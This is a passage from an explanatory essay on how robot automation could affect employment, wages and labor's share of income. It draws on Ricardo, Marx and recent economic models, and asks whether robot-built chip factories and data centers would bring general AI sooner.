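Local support for this building would also depend on jobs. Huang's claim that AI creates work because people have to build its infrastructure resembles an argument economists made in the early nineteenth century, that people who lost their jobs to machines could find new ones making machines.

### Who makes the machines

The economist David Ricardo explained why he no longer believed that machinery always helped workers in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He had assumed that if a stocking maker needed fewer people, the money that used to pay them would hire them to make something else. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think that automation in the textile industry probably changed his mind.

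Ricardo gives the example of a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers usually produce £15,000 of food and other necessities a year. One year, half of them build a machine instead. Nobody loses a job that year, but at the end of it the capitalist has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessities. Taking the usual £2,000 profit leaves £5,500 for wages. The capitalist is as rich as before but can employ fewer than half as many people. The jobs disappear once the machine is finished, much as construction jobs do when a data center opens.

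Ricardo didn't think the loss had to last. Cheaper goods would let owners save more, and they would hire people again as they invested those savings. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and create no jobs at home. Even a machine needs some workers, he wrote, since "it cannot be made but with the contribution of their labour".

Karl Marx argued in *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery* that making a machine employs fewer people than the machine replaces. He imagined a carpet maker who buys a £1,500 machine instead of paying 50 workers £30 a year each. The £1,500 has to cover materials and the machine maker's profit as well as wages. If a third of it pays mechanics at the same rate, it employs about 17 of them for a year, while the carpet workers lose 500 job-years if the machine lasts ten years. Miners and ironworkers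 also gain some work, but Marx argued that the total work gained must be less than the work lost, or the carpets would be no cheaper.

His argument holds only if output stays the same. Marx accepted that cheaper goods could sell so well that other industries hired more people, and the number of miners had risen enormously with the factory system. He also accepted that growing wealth created work on canals, docks, tunnels and bridges. But he thought new industries employed too few people to make up for the losses. In 1861 the railways, gas, telegraphs, photography and steam navigation together employed about 94,000 people in England and Wales, just over 1% of the eight million he counted.

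Marx also saw that machines were taking over machine-making. Early factories depended on skilled craftsmen, whose numbers could grow only slowly, so industry had to "construct machines by machines", as he wrote in *Capital Volume One*. One of his examples is Henry Maudslay's slide rest, which held a cutting tool and guided it along the metal, as skilled workers had done by hand. But people still ran the lathes and mined the iron, so building more machines still took some human work.

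Full automation would remove that link. The number of people who build infrastructure depends on how much building there is and on people's share of the work:

human work = total building work × share that people do

If the human share of the work is zero throughout the supply chain, no amount of building creates jobs. Owners could then invest their savings in machines made by other machines, so new investment would not lead to the rehiring that Ricardo hoped for.

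### Why hiring could rise first

Before that happens, building could grow faster than people's share of it shrinks. Here is an invented example:

| Doublings of building work | Total work | Share that people do | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| 3 | 800 | 20% | 160 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 5% | 80 |

Human work grows as long as people's share of the work falls by less than half each time building doubles. In this example, human work doubles and then drops below its starting level, even though building never slows down.

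Partial automation can also make the remaining human work more valuable. Growiec finds in *Automation, Partial and Full* that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for people to do the other steps, while automating the whole task lowers demand for human work. If robots can lay cable but people must connect it, cheaper cable-laying creates more work for the people who connect it, until robots can do that too.

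Binder expects many people to move into physical work at this stage because the boom would attract them, as investors compete for construction workers and idle factories start up again. Davidson and Hadshar expect the same shift in *The Industrial Explosion*, but because AI will have made people's mental work worthless. Competition for electricians raises their pay, but many former office workers seeking building jobs would lower it, especially if AI guidance let them do skilled work with little training. Employment in the trades could therefore rise a great deal while pay fell.

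Something similar happened to England's hand-loom weavers. According to Marx, spinning machines made yarn so cheap and plentiful that weavers at first had full-time work and earned more. This drew people into the trade until there were 800,000 weavers, and then the power loom displaced them. Acemoglu and Johnson note that weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even though cotton became one of Britain's largest industries.

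The hiring boom from robots would probably be shorter. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 2*, the number of robots reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year if plants run around the clock. Even 100 million robots working nearly nonstop would do the work of about 400 million people, more than the US workforce.

### The most an employer would pay

Once a robot can do exactly what a worker does, no employer has a reason to pay the worker more than the robot costs. A robot's owner needs to earn a return on its price and cover its wear, so the lowest rent that makes it worth owning is

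hourly cost = price × (yearly return + yearly wear) ÷ hours worked per year

Suppose a robot costs $30,000, its owner wants a 10% return, and it loses 20% of its value each year. It costs its owner $9,000 a year, or about $1.03 an hour if it works all 8,760 hours. If it works half as fast as a person, matching an hour of human work costs about $2.

Power and compute add less than a dollar an hour. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* assumes that a robot uses about one kilowatt, which costs ten cents an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The series' central estimate is that a $425,000 server could control about 30 robots at once. With the same return and wear, the server adds 49 cents per robot-hour, plus about four cents for its electricity, which brings the total to about $1.65 an hour.

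Compute is the most uncertain part of this estimate. If each robot needed 100 times as much, which is within Carlsmith's range for the human brain, it would cost about $54 an hour, and a worker earning $30 would be cheaper. Whether robots can undercut people may therefore depend much more on the cost of running their AI than on the cost of their bodies.

Fast growth would also raise the ceiling that robot costs put on human wages. In von Neumann's model, the interest rate equals the maximum growth rate, so in an economy that could grow at 60% a year, nobody would own robots for a 10% return. At a 60% return, the robot's body alone would cost $2.74 an hour.

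Scarcity could raise it much further. Suppose employers want 50 million robots at a dollar an hour, but there are only ten million. They will bid up the rent until it comes close to the wage of the people whom one more robot could replace. The price of making a robot doesn't limit its rent until factories can make enough of them:

| What a robot's body earns | Rent per year | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
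| 10% return after wear | $9,000 | $1.03 |
| 60% return after wear | $24,000 | $2.74 |
| Moderate shortage | $100,000 | $11.42 |
| Severe shortage | $262,800 | $30.00 |

In a severe shortage, robots would not push down a $30 wage at all. But each robot would earn almost nine times its price every year, giving investors a strong reason to build more. Wages would then fall as fast as factories could expand, so the gearbox and chip bottlenecks that delay the first doublings would also delay the fall in wages.

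These figures use today's prices. Robots would make many goods cheaper, so $1.65 would buy more than it does now. But prices would have to fall by about 94% for $1.65 to buy what $30 buys today. Things that depend on scarce land, such as a house in a crowded city, might not get cheaper at all.

### How wages could rise while labor's share disappears

The ceiling applies only to jobs that robots can do equally well. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025) examine wages across the whole economy. They find that once machines can replace people closely enough in production, growth rises sharply and labor's share of income normally falls toward zero. Wages could rise or fall. If output grew from 100 to 1,000 while labor's share fell from 60% to 10%, total pay would rise from 60 to 100.

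They compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as everyone already there, wages return to their old level once there are enough buildings and tools for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, total pay for the original workers rises because the groups can specialize, though people who compete directly with the newcomers may lose. The argument depends on *constant returns to scale*, which means that doubling all the workers and machines doubles output. That fails if they also need something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Their results for automated production are:

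| How well machines replace people | Scarce natural resources? | Labor's share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely, but imperfectly | No | Falls toward zero | Rise fast |
| Perfectly | No | Falls toward zero | Stagnate |
| Closely, but imperfectly | Yes | Falls toward zero | Could rise or fall |
| Perfectly | Yes | Falls toward zero | Fall toward zero |

These results assume that new technology mainly improves machines. If it made people more productive too, wages could do better.

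Scarce resources hold down wages less than the table might suggest, unless robots are almost perfect substitutes for people. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, whether wages rise depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and people. Natural resources now account for less than 5% of income. If their share stayed at 5%, wages would still rise unless the elasticity was above 20, far higher than the 0.5 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks today. If their share were 20%, the threshold would fall to 5. Wages could therefore rise if people remained even slightly better than robots at some important work, but might not if robots matched them at everything.

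There is one more way for wages to fall. Owners who can build robots may stop buying trucks and tools for people, which makes those people less productive. In one of the models, wages are proportional to

*A* ÷ *θ*^*α*

where *A* is general productivity, *θ* is how much work a robot does for its cost, and *α* is the share of income that goes to ordinary equipment. If that share is a third, making robots eight times as productive halves wages. They don't fall eightfold because the return on capital rises fourfold, as in the calculation with a 60% return. Wages would recover if general productivity doubled.

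The same model covers robots that arrive without any breakthrough. If robot technology stays the same while wages slowly rise, firms start using robots only when human labor becomes as expensive as robot labor. After that, adding machines no longer raises wages, but improvements in general productivity still do. Binder describes a much harsher case, because his robots would be far cheaper than people from the start.

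### Could workers opt out?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more optimistic about total pay, although he finds that labor's share goes to zero. In his model, general AI can do any work with enough compute, and a worker can earn no more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. He argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before general AI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without it and produce what they used to.

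That works only if people and compute are the only scarce resources. The people in the zone would need fields, metal and energy, and they would have to outbid the robots' owners for them. Ricardo described a farmer who replaces 50 workers with horses because the workers' food would produce more if it went to the horses. The workers can't go on farming because the horses are eating what the land grows. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Senior wrote that machinery could lower wages in general in only two ways, one of which was by using up more of what workers would have consumed than it produces.

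The solar panels that power robots could compete with crops for land. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but argues that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if wages fell, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. In that case, people who owned no land could still be worse off.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also think the gains to workers are much less certain than Restrepo suggests. His comparison starts from an economy with no automation, but people today already work alongside a lot of it. They point to research showing that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

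How quickly wages changed would depend on whether companies had enough compute. Restrepo finds that if compute were scarce, wages would adjust gradually as companies automated one kind of work after another. If compute were plentiful and companies were waiting only for better AI, each new AI ability could cause a sudden drop in wages. Workers with the last skills that AI lacked might earn large premiums until AI learned those too.

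Compute looks scarce enough to matter for some years. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI were as efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. At the same pace, it would match the world's eight billion human brains in about eight years. This estimate uses Carlsmith's central figure for the brain's computing power, so it could be off by several years in either direction.

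### What earlier robots did to jobs

Studies of industrial robots have found mixed effects on employment. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007 and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. A later study of Germany led by Wolfgang Dauth found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs but not total employment, because service industries hired more people. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries and found that robots did not significantly reduce total employment, although less-skilled workers' share of it fell.

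The three studies agree more than they seem to, since all are consistent with robots taking over certain jobs and the effect on everyone else depending on whether other industries are hiring. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative similarly says that automation since 1980 has lowered real wages for the workers it affected, and that workers are more likely to share in AI's benefits if it creates new tasks for them.

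This evidence about assisted production suggests that the first humanoids could hurt particular towns and trades even if national employment held up. It can't show what would happen under full automation, because those robots did only a few factory tasks and people could move to work that no machine could do. New tasks would also stop protecting people under full automation because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, machines that matched all human abilities could do any new task that people could.

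### Work that people want people to do

Some work might stay human because customers prefer that people do it. Binder gives babysitting and singing as examples. Trammell and Korinek mention Korinek's suggestions of childcare, sports, the arts and religious services, as well as people who oversee AI and have the final say about its values. They note that people still spend a lot on horses and sailboats, long after engines replaced most of them.

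Restrepo doubts that a human touch would protect many jobs. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI that knew them perfectly and never tired could do better, or would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because a machine made it. These objections are good for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but weaker for sports. Thompson and colleagues argue that compute can't replace athletes because fans pay to see human struggle and achievement.

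If customers did insist on people, a small share of spending could support a lot of pay. Workers now receive about two-thirds of US income, so if output grew 20-fold, spending a little over 3% of it on human work would match today's total pay. Ricardo argued similarly that workers gain more when the rich spend money on servants than when they buy fine furniture. Marx reported that England and Wales had 1,208,648 servants by 1861, slightly more than the number of people working in textile factories and mines combined. He called them "modern domestic slaves", a reminder that jobs only people can do aren't necessarily good jobs.

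Wages would depend on whether there were enough of these jobs. If everyone who wanted one could get one, factories would have to match their pay or use robots, and the ceiling of $1.65 would affect nobody. If there were too few, people would compete for them and pay would fall toward what robots cost. Childcare could employ many people because each adult can look after only a few children, but singing would employ far fewer because one singer can entertain millions.

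### Who would own the machines

If labor's share of income fell toward zero, most people's income would depend on what they owned or what governments gave them. Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of compute, and suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. If output grew tenfold and nearly all of it went to owners, a 10% tax on their income would raise about as much as the economy produces today.

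Getting governments to keep sharing the money would be harder. Binder argues that rulers have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A government that could tax robots and fight with them would not need its citizens for either, much like a government that lives on oil revenue. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. A universal income would be easy to cut in either situation. Giving everyone shares in the machines might be safer, but only if courts and governments kept respecting those shares.

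Countries might also hesitate to tax automated factories for fear that they would move elsewhere. Ricardo worried that workers would lose their jobs if capital left. An automated factory employs few people, so a government has less reason to offer it tax breaks to protect jobs. But if the factory left, the government would still lose tax revenue and, if Binder is right, military strength.

Workers would have the most bargaining power during the building boom, when investors would still need electricians and machinists, and need them more than ever. That might be the best time for workers to negotiate a lasting share in the machines, but high pay might also make negotiating one seem least urgent then.

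## Whether robot production would bring general AI sooner or later

The same building boom could change when general AI arrives. In Altman's picture, robots build the chip factories and data centers that AI runs on, so more robots lead to more compute, which leads to better AI. But to run without people, this production chain must also do the mental work, so general AI or something very close to it must already exist by then. If the chain needs general AI to run, it can't bring about the first one.

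The two conditions aren't quite identical, since machines could in principle run every mine and factory without being able to write a good legal brief. But production includes diagnosing faults, redesigning parts and planning new plants in hundreds of industries, and a system that could do all this would probably manage most other office work too. Robots can therefore hasten general AI only during the period of assisted production.

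That period could be short. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect machines to master mental work before physical work, for three reasons. Mental work covers a narrower range of tasks, at least in fields such as AI research. It produces documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. It also happens on computers, where physical obstacles don't slow it down.

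Davidson and Hadshar also expect robots to improve more slowly than AI. The amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, which together make AI nearly three times as efficient each year. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training finishes, but would need years to build millions of robots.

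Cotra expects companies to automate the physical and software sides in parallel, and her ten-year forecast of self-sufficient AI (Cotra and Lee) depends on this. Both views could be right, hers about when the work starts and Davidson and Hadshar's about when it finishes. Companies are already working on both sides, so robots have some chance of helping before general AI arrives.

### Robots that build servers and solar farms

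Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers for Nvidia, said in October 2025 that it would use humanoids at its Houston plant. Reuters' *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the target. *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026) reported that by the spring, the plan was for "fewer than 10" humanoids on one production line, starting in mid-April. The robots have wheels and simple grippers. At a trade show, Foxconn demonstrated them moving parts and fastening screws, and one of its engineers said the company had no timeline for harder tasks.

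Specialized robots may matter more than humanoids. In October, Nvidia and Foxconn (also called Hon Hai) announced that robots had improved the success rates of critical steps in assembling Nvidia's GB300 server racks (Focus Taiwan, *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates*, 2026). Foxconn's annual technology show that autumn gave robots less attention than the year before and featured industrial and medical machines instead of two-legged humanoids (Liao, *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*, 2026).

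Better assembly could increase the supply of servers if assembly is what limits it. Customers have booked Foxconn's AI server production through 2028, according to *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026). But Cotra thinks the main bottleneck is TSMC, which makes the chips, and faster assembly can't increase the supply of servers if there aren't enough chips.

Robots are also starting to build power plants. Planted, a Californian company that installs solar panels with robots, raised $31.8 million in September to expand its fleet (Proctor, 2026, *Planted Raises $31.8 Million to Accelerate Autonomous Solar Deployment*). The engineering firm Burns & McDonnell has agreed to use Gritt's robots on large solar projects (Ojha, 2026, *Burns & McDonnell, Gritt partner on AI-powered solar construction*). Solar farms suit robots because crews repeat the same few steps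 thousands of times in the open. Robots will probably take longer to do much of the work in data centers, because wiring, pipes and cooling equipment are packed into a building where several trades work around each other.

Even free construction would increase AI compute only modestly, because most of the money goes to chips. A forum post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, estimates that a five-gigawatt data center campus would cost $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. If robots did all the building for free, the same $200 billion would buy about 43% more compute. The world's AI compute now grows that much in less than five months. To have a larger effect, robots would have to lower the cost of making chips or let companies make many more of them.

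Robots could also shorten construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the size of a computing project adds about a year between starting it and using it, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Faster construction could recover some of those five years, but not all of them, because part of the delay comes from investors waiting to see a return before committing to a larger project.

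### Can robots keep up with AI's growth?

AI companies have been increasing their compute much faster than a robot economy could grow in most of Binder's estimates. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A production chain that doubles every year can't sustain either rate by itself.

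Better chips would help, though. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. If production doubled every year and chips kept improving that fast, compute would grow about threefold a year (2 × 1.49). That is slightly faster than the latest annual increase in the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts at 2.6-fold. Fourfold growth would require production to double every eight and a half months, which is possible under Binder's faster estimates only if owners reinvest almost everything.

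The leading AI companies have increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In the article's example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20%. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they would use about 80% within five years. If the world total grows only 2.6-fold a year, they would reach that share in a little over three years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

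Training compute will soon lose another source of growth: longer training runs, which have contributed about a third of its growth since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense and that runs for the leading models will reach that length around 2027. To keep training compute growing as fast as before, companies would then have to use more chips at once.

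Money may run short too. Total spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer take over other people's compute, fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow or raise money from shareholders for a while, but probably not enough to double their spending every year.

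The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI finds only weak evidence that growth has slowed further. Robots would add little to growth this fast at first. They would matter much more if spending leveled off, because they could make each dollar buy more factories.

### What slower compute growth would cost

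*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI. It measures progress by *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would take to do the longest software tasks that an AI can complete with a given success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months.

In their model, an AI's time horizon depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also take compute. New ideas get harder to find, so algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing. Since companies have increased both uses of compute at a steady rate, the model reduces to

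growth in time horizon = *c* × growth in compute

where *c* is a constant and both growth rates are in doublings per year. If compute growth drops from fourfold a year (two doublings) to twofold (one doubling), the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

Whitfill and his co-authors test part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, although the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider the test decisive.

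Under OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute growth slows around 2028, the model projects that AI would first complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 rather than 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress needed to reach it would have to come after the slowdown.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much robots could help. The table takes fourfold growth in compute as the past rate and asks how long AI would take to progress from one-day tasks to one-month tasks, which is about 4.4 doublings:

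| Growth in compute per year | What could produce it | Time for the time horizon to double | From one-day to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025 | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| 3-fold | Production doubles yearly and chips keep improving | 9 months | 3.2 years |
| 2-fold | Production doubles every two years or so and chips keep improving | 14 months | 5.1 years |
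| 1.5-fold | Spending stays flat and chips keep improving | 24 months | 8.8 years |

If spending stopped growing, a robot chain that doubled every year could recover most of the lost speed. But if spending slows around 2028, robots would probably arrive too late to prevent the slowdown, though they might shorten it. Binder expects the first doubling of the wider economy to take four to five years, even with full automation. Epoch AI forecasts that humanoid production will reach a few million a year by the end of 2030 if demand takes off in 2027.

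AI progress may also depend less on compute than the formula assumes. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, according to a summary by Globaia. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI that helps researchers. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that researchers' work doesn't limit progress in algorithms. If AI researchers can make up for missing chips, a slowdown would delay AI less than the table suggests, and robots would save less time.

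### Competing for workers, power and chips

Robots could also delay AI by using resources that data centers need. Suppose investors have $100 billion. If they spend it on data centers now, AI companies get more compute as soon as the buildings open. If they spend it on robots and factories that take four and a half years to double, they can build twice as many data centers later but have none until then. That choice would delay a general AI otherwise due in 2029 but hasten one due in 2040.

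For now, the robot industry is too small to make much difference to when general AI arrives. UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids was about $83 million in the first half of 2026, while AI companies and their suppliers were spending at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year. The robot industry would have to become far larger before it took much money away from data centers.

By Binder's estimates, 20 million robots and the servers controlling them would draw about 28 gigawatts. That is roughly 15 times what OpenAI's data centers could draw at the end of 2025, but less than 0.2% of the world's energy use. The robots would also be spread across many sites, so they wouldn't all have to wait for the same few grid connections.

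The same fleet would need about five million AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, and that total is growing quickly. If Binder's figure is right, chips for robots would be a small part of the supply by the time there were 20 million robots. If it is far too low, robot makers and AI companies would compete for most of the world's chips.

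AI companies might then outbid robot users for computing power, which would delay the robots. A company that earns a lot from each hour of compute can pay more for it than a warehouse owner who wants a robot to move pallets. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI suspects this was mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity.

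Machine tools are a more likely source of conflict. The same machines cut gears for robots and parts for gas turbines, and Binder's model starts with far too few of them. If robot factories bought most of the new machine tools, turbine and transformer makers would expand more slowly. Robot makers could reduce the conflict by converting car plants, which already have many of the tools they need.

Robots might relieve shortages of skilled workers first, but it isn't clear that these shortages have delayed the largest data centers, since their developers can outbid other builders for workers. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and builders can finish a gigawatt data center in about two years. Shortages may still have delayed smaller sites, and the largest ones might have opened sooner with more electricians.

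Chip factories are more exposed because their workers are harder to replace. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate in Cotra and Lee, said that the lack of trained people comes up whenever Americans discuss making more chips at home. If these factories lack the unwritten expertise that Lee worries about, adding workers, human or robotic, might not be enough.

Robots probably can't relieve these shortages in the next few years. A gigawatt data center started now would open around the end of 2028, but a sales director at the robotics company Solomon told Tuddenham and Sahota in April that humanoids might need about three more years, until 2029, to become fully functional in real workplaces. Manufacturers would still have to produce them in large numbers. Building the robot factories would also require electricians before robots could replace any. Epoch AI estimates that building factories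 able to make ten million humanoids a year would take 40,000 construction workers, about half the number that nonresidential specialty contractors added in the past year.

### Does general AI need experience in the physical world?

Robots might also help by collecting data. Leo Guo, a general manager at Foxconn, described a "data flywheel" in which robots record data as they work, engineers use it to improve them, and more companies then use the robots and collect more data. Tuddenham and Sahota report that a lack of such data is holding back humanoids in factories generally. Foxconn trains its robots partly in simulation, which is cheaper but doesn't match real physics exactly.

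A million robots working nonstop would record a million years of experience in a year, but if they mostly fastened the same screw, an AI would learn very little from them after the first few days. If robots learn best from a broad mix of tasks, as Cotra expects, an AI could learn more from a few thousand robots doing varied work than from a million on assembly lines.

General AI probably doesn't need robots to do most office jobs, since language models learned to write code without bodies. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that AI research is done on computers, and that the companies doing it can generate all the data they need to automate it. If AI research leads to general AI, robots' experience may help but isn't necessary.

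Some cognitive work does depend on physical tests. Chip engineers, for example, have to wait for test wafers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that require slow or expensive experiments. Robots that ran experiments day and night could help those fields, but they would collect data about materials and machines rather than about how to move.

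Binder argues that general AI could operate robots because it could do every remote job. Physical experience matters most for this argument, because some remote jobs, such as driving an excavator from an office, already require a feel for how machines respond. An AI could do nearly all office work and still be poor at these jobs. Data from robots seems more likely to shorten the time between general AI and full automation than to bring general AI itself much sooner.

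### What could speed AI up after it arrives

Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can help improve its own successors, and robots are only one way to do that. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops. AI could write better software, design better chips, or run the robots that build more chip factories. They compare the loops by *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it:

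| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress would accelerate from this loop alone | Chance together with the loops above | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adopt a design and make enough chips | 65% | 75% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | 100,000-fold with energy collected on Earth |

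The probability estimates are very rough and leave out regulation and war. They also describe what would happen after AI had fully automated each kind of work.

Progress in a feedback loop accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the output. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of mental effort (range 0.4 to 3.6). In a simple model where all past effort counts and AI supplies all the new effort, a value of 1.2 means each doubling of efficiency would take 11% less time than the one before, so the eleventh would take about a third as long as the first. At 0.8, each doubling would take 19% longer than the one before.

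The figure for chip production starts at almost exactly one, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories. Better robots push it above one, while poorer ores push it down. Davidson and his co-authors therefore think this loop, though the slowest, is the most likely to accelerate in the end. Its initial speed depends on how much of the production chain robots have taken over. Robots that only install finished equipment in chip factories could speed up chip production fairly soon, but robots that make the machines that make lithography machines would take much longer to have an effect.

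The software estimate counts only mental effort, while Whitfill and his co-authors count only compute. This is probably the most important disagreement for judging how much robots matter. If AI research mainly needs more thinking, millions of AI researchers could improve software for months or years on existing chips. But if it mainly needs more experiments, those researchers would spend much of their time waiting for compute, and progress would depend on new chip factories. An appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' paper lets progress depend on both labor and compute but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

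The METR estimate is some evidence that labor is important, since AI assistance seems to have sped up Anthropic's progress without faster growth in training compute. But METR found that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. So the software loop still needs people, as the robot chain does, though its measured effect is already larger. Epoch AI finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, so the amount of AI labor in research is rising much faster than the number of chips.

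Davidson and colleagues consider three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, advances in software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress, so AI improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until robots have built many more chip factories. In the bumpy one, better software raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then stalls. In the rapid one, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to design and build chips.

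A thousandfold increase is about the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier language models. If software stalled after one such jump, a robot chain that doubled every year would take ten years to produce the next one with today's chips, or a little over six if chips kept improving by 49% a year. Robot production would then determine how fast AI improved. In the rapid scenario, AI would far surpass people before many new factories opened, and robots would mainly determine how many copies of it could run.

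The slower paths would probably involve more countries. Better software could give a large lead to whoever already owned the most chips, most likely companies in the United States. A long expansion of chip factories would also need mines, power plants and builders. Davidson and colleagues think this would favor places that can build industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. Few actors might still control the first doublings, because nearly all of the new factories would need lithography machines from ASML.
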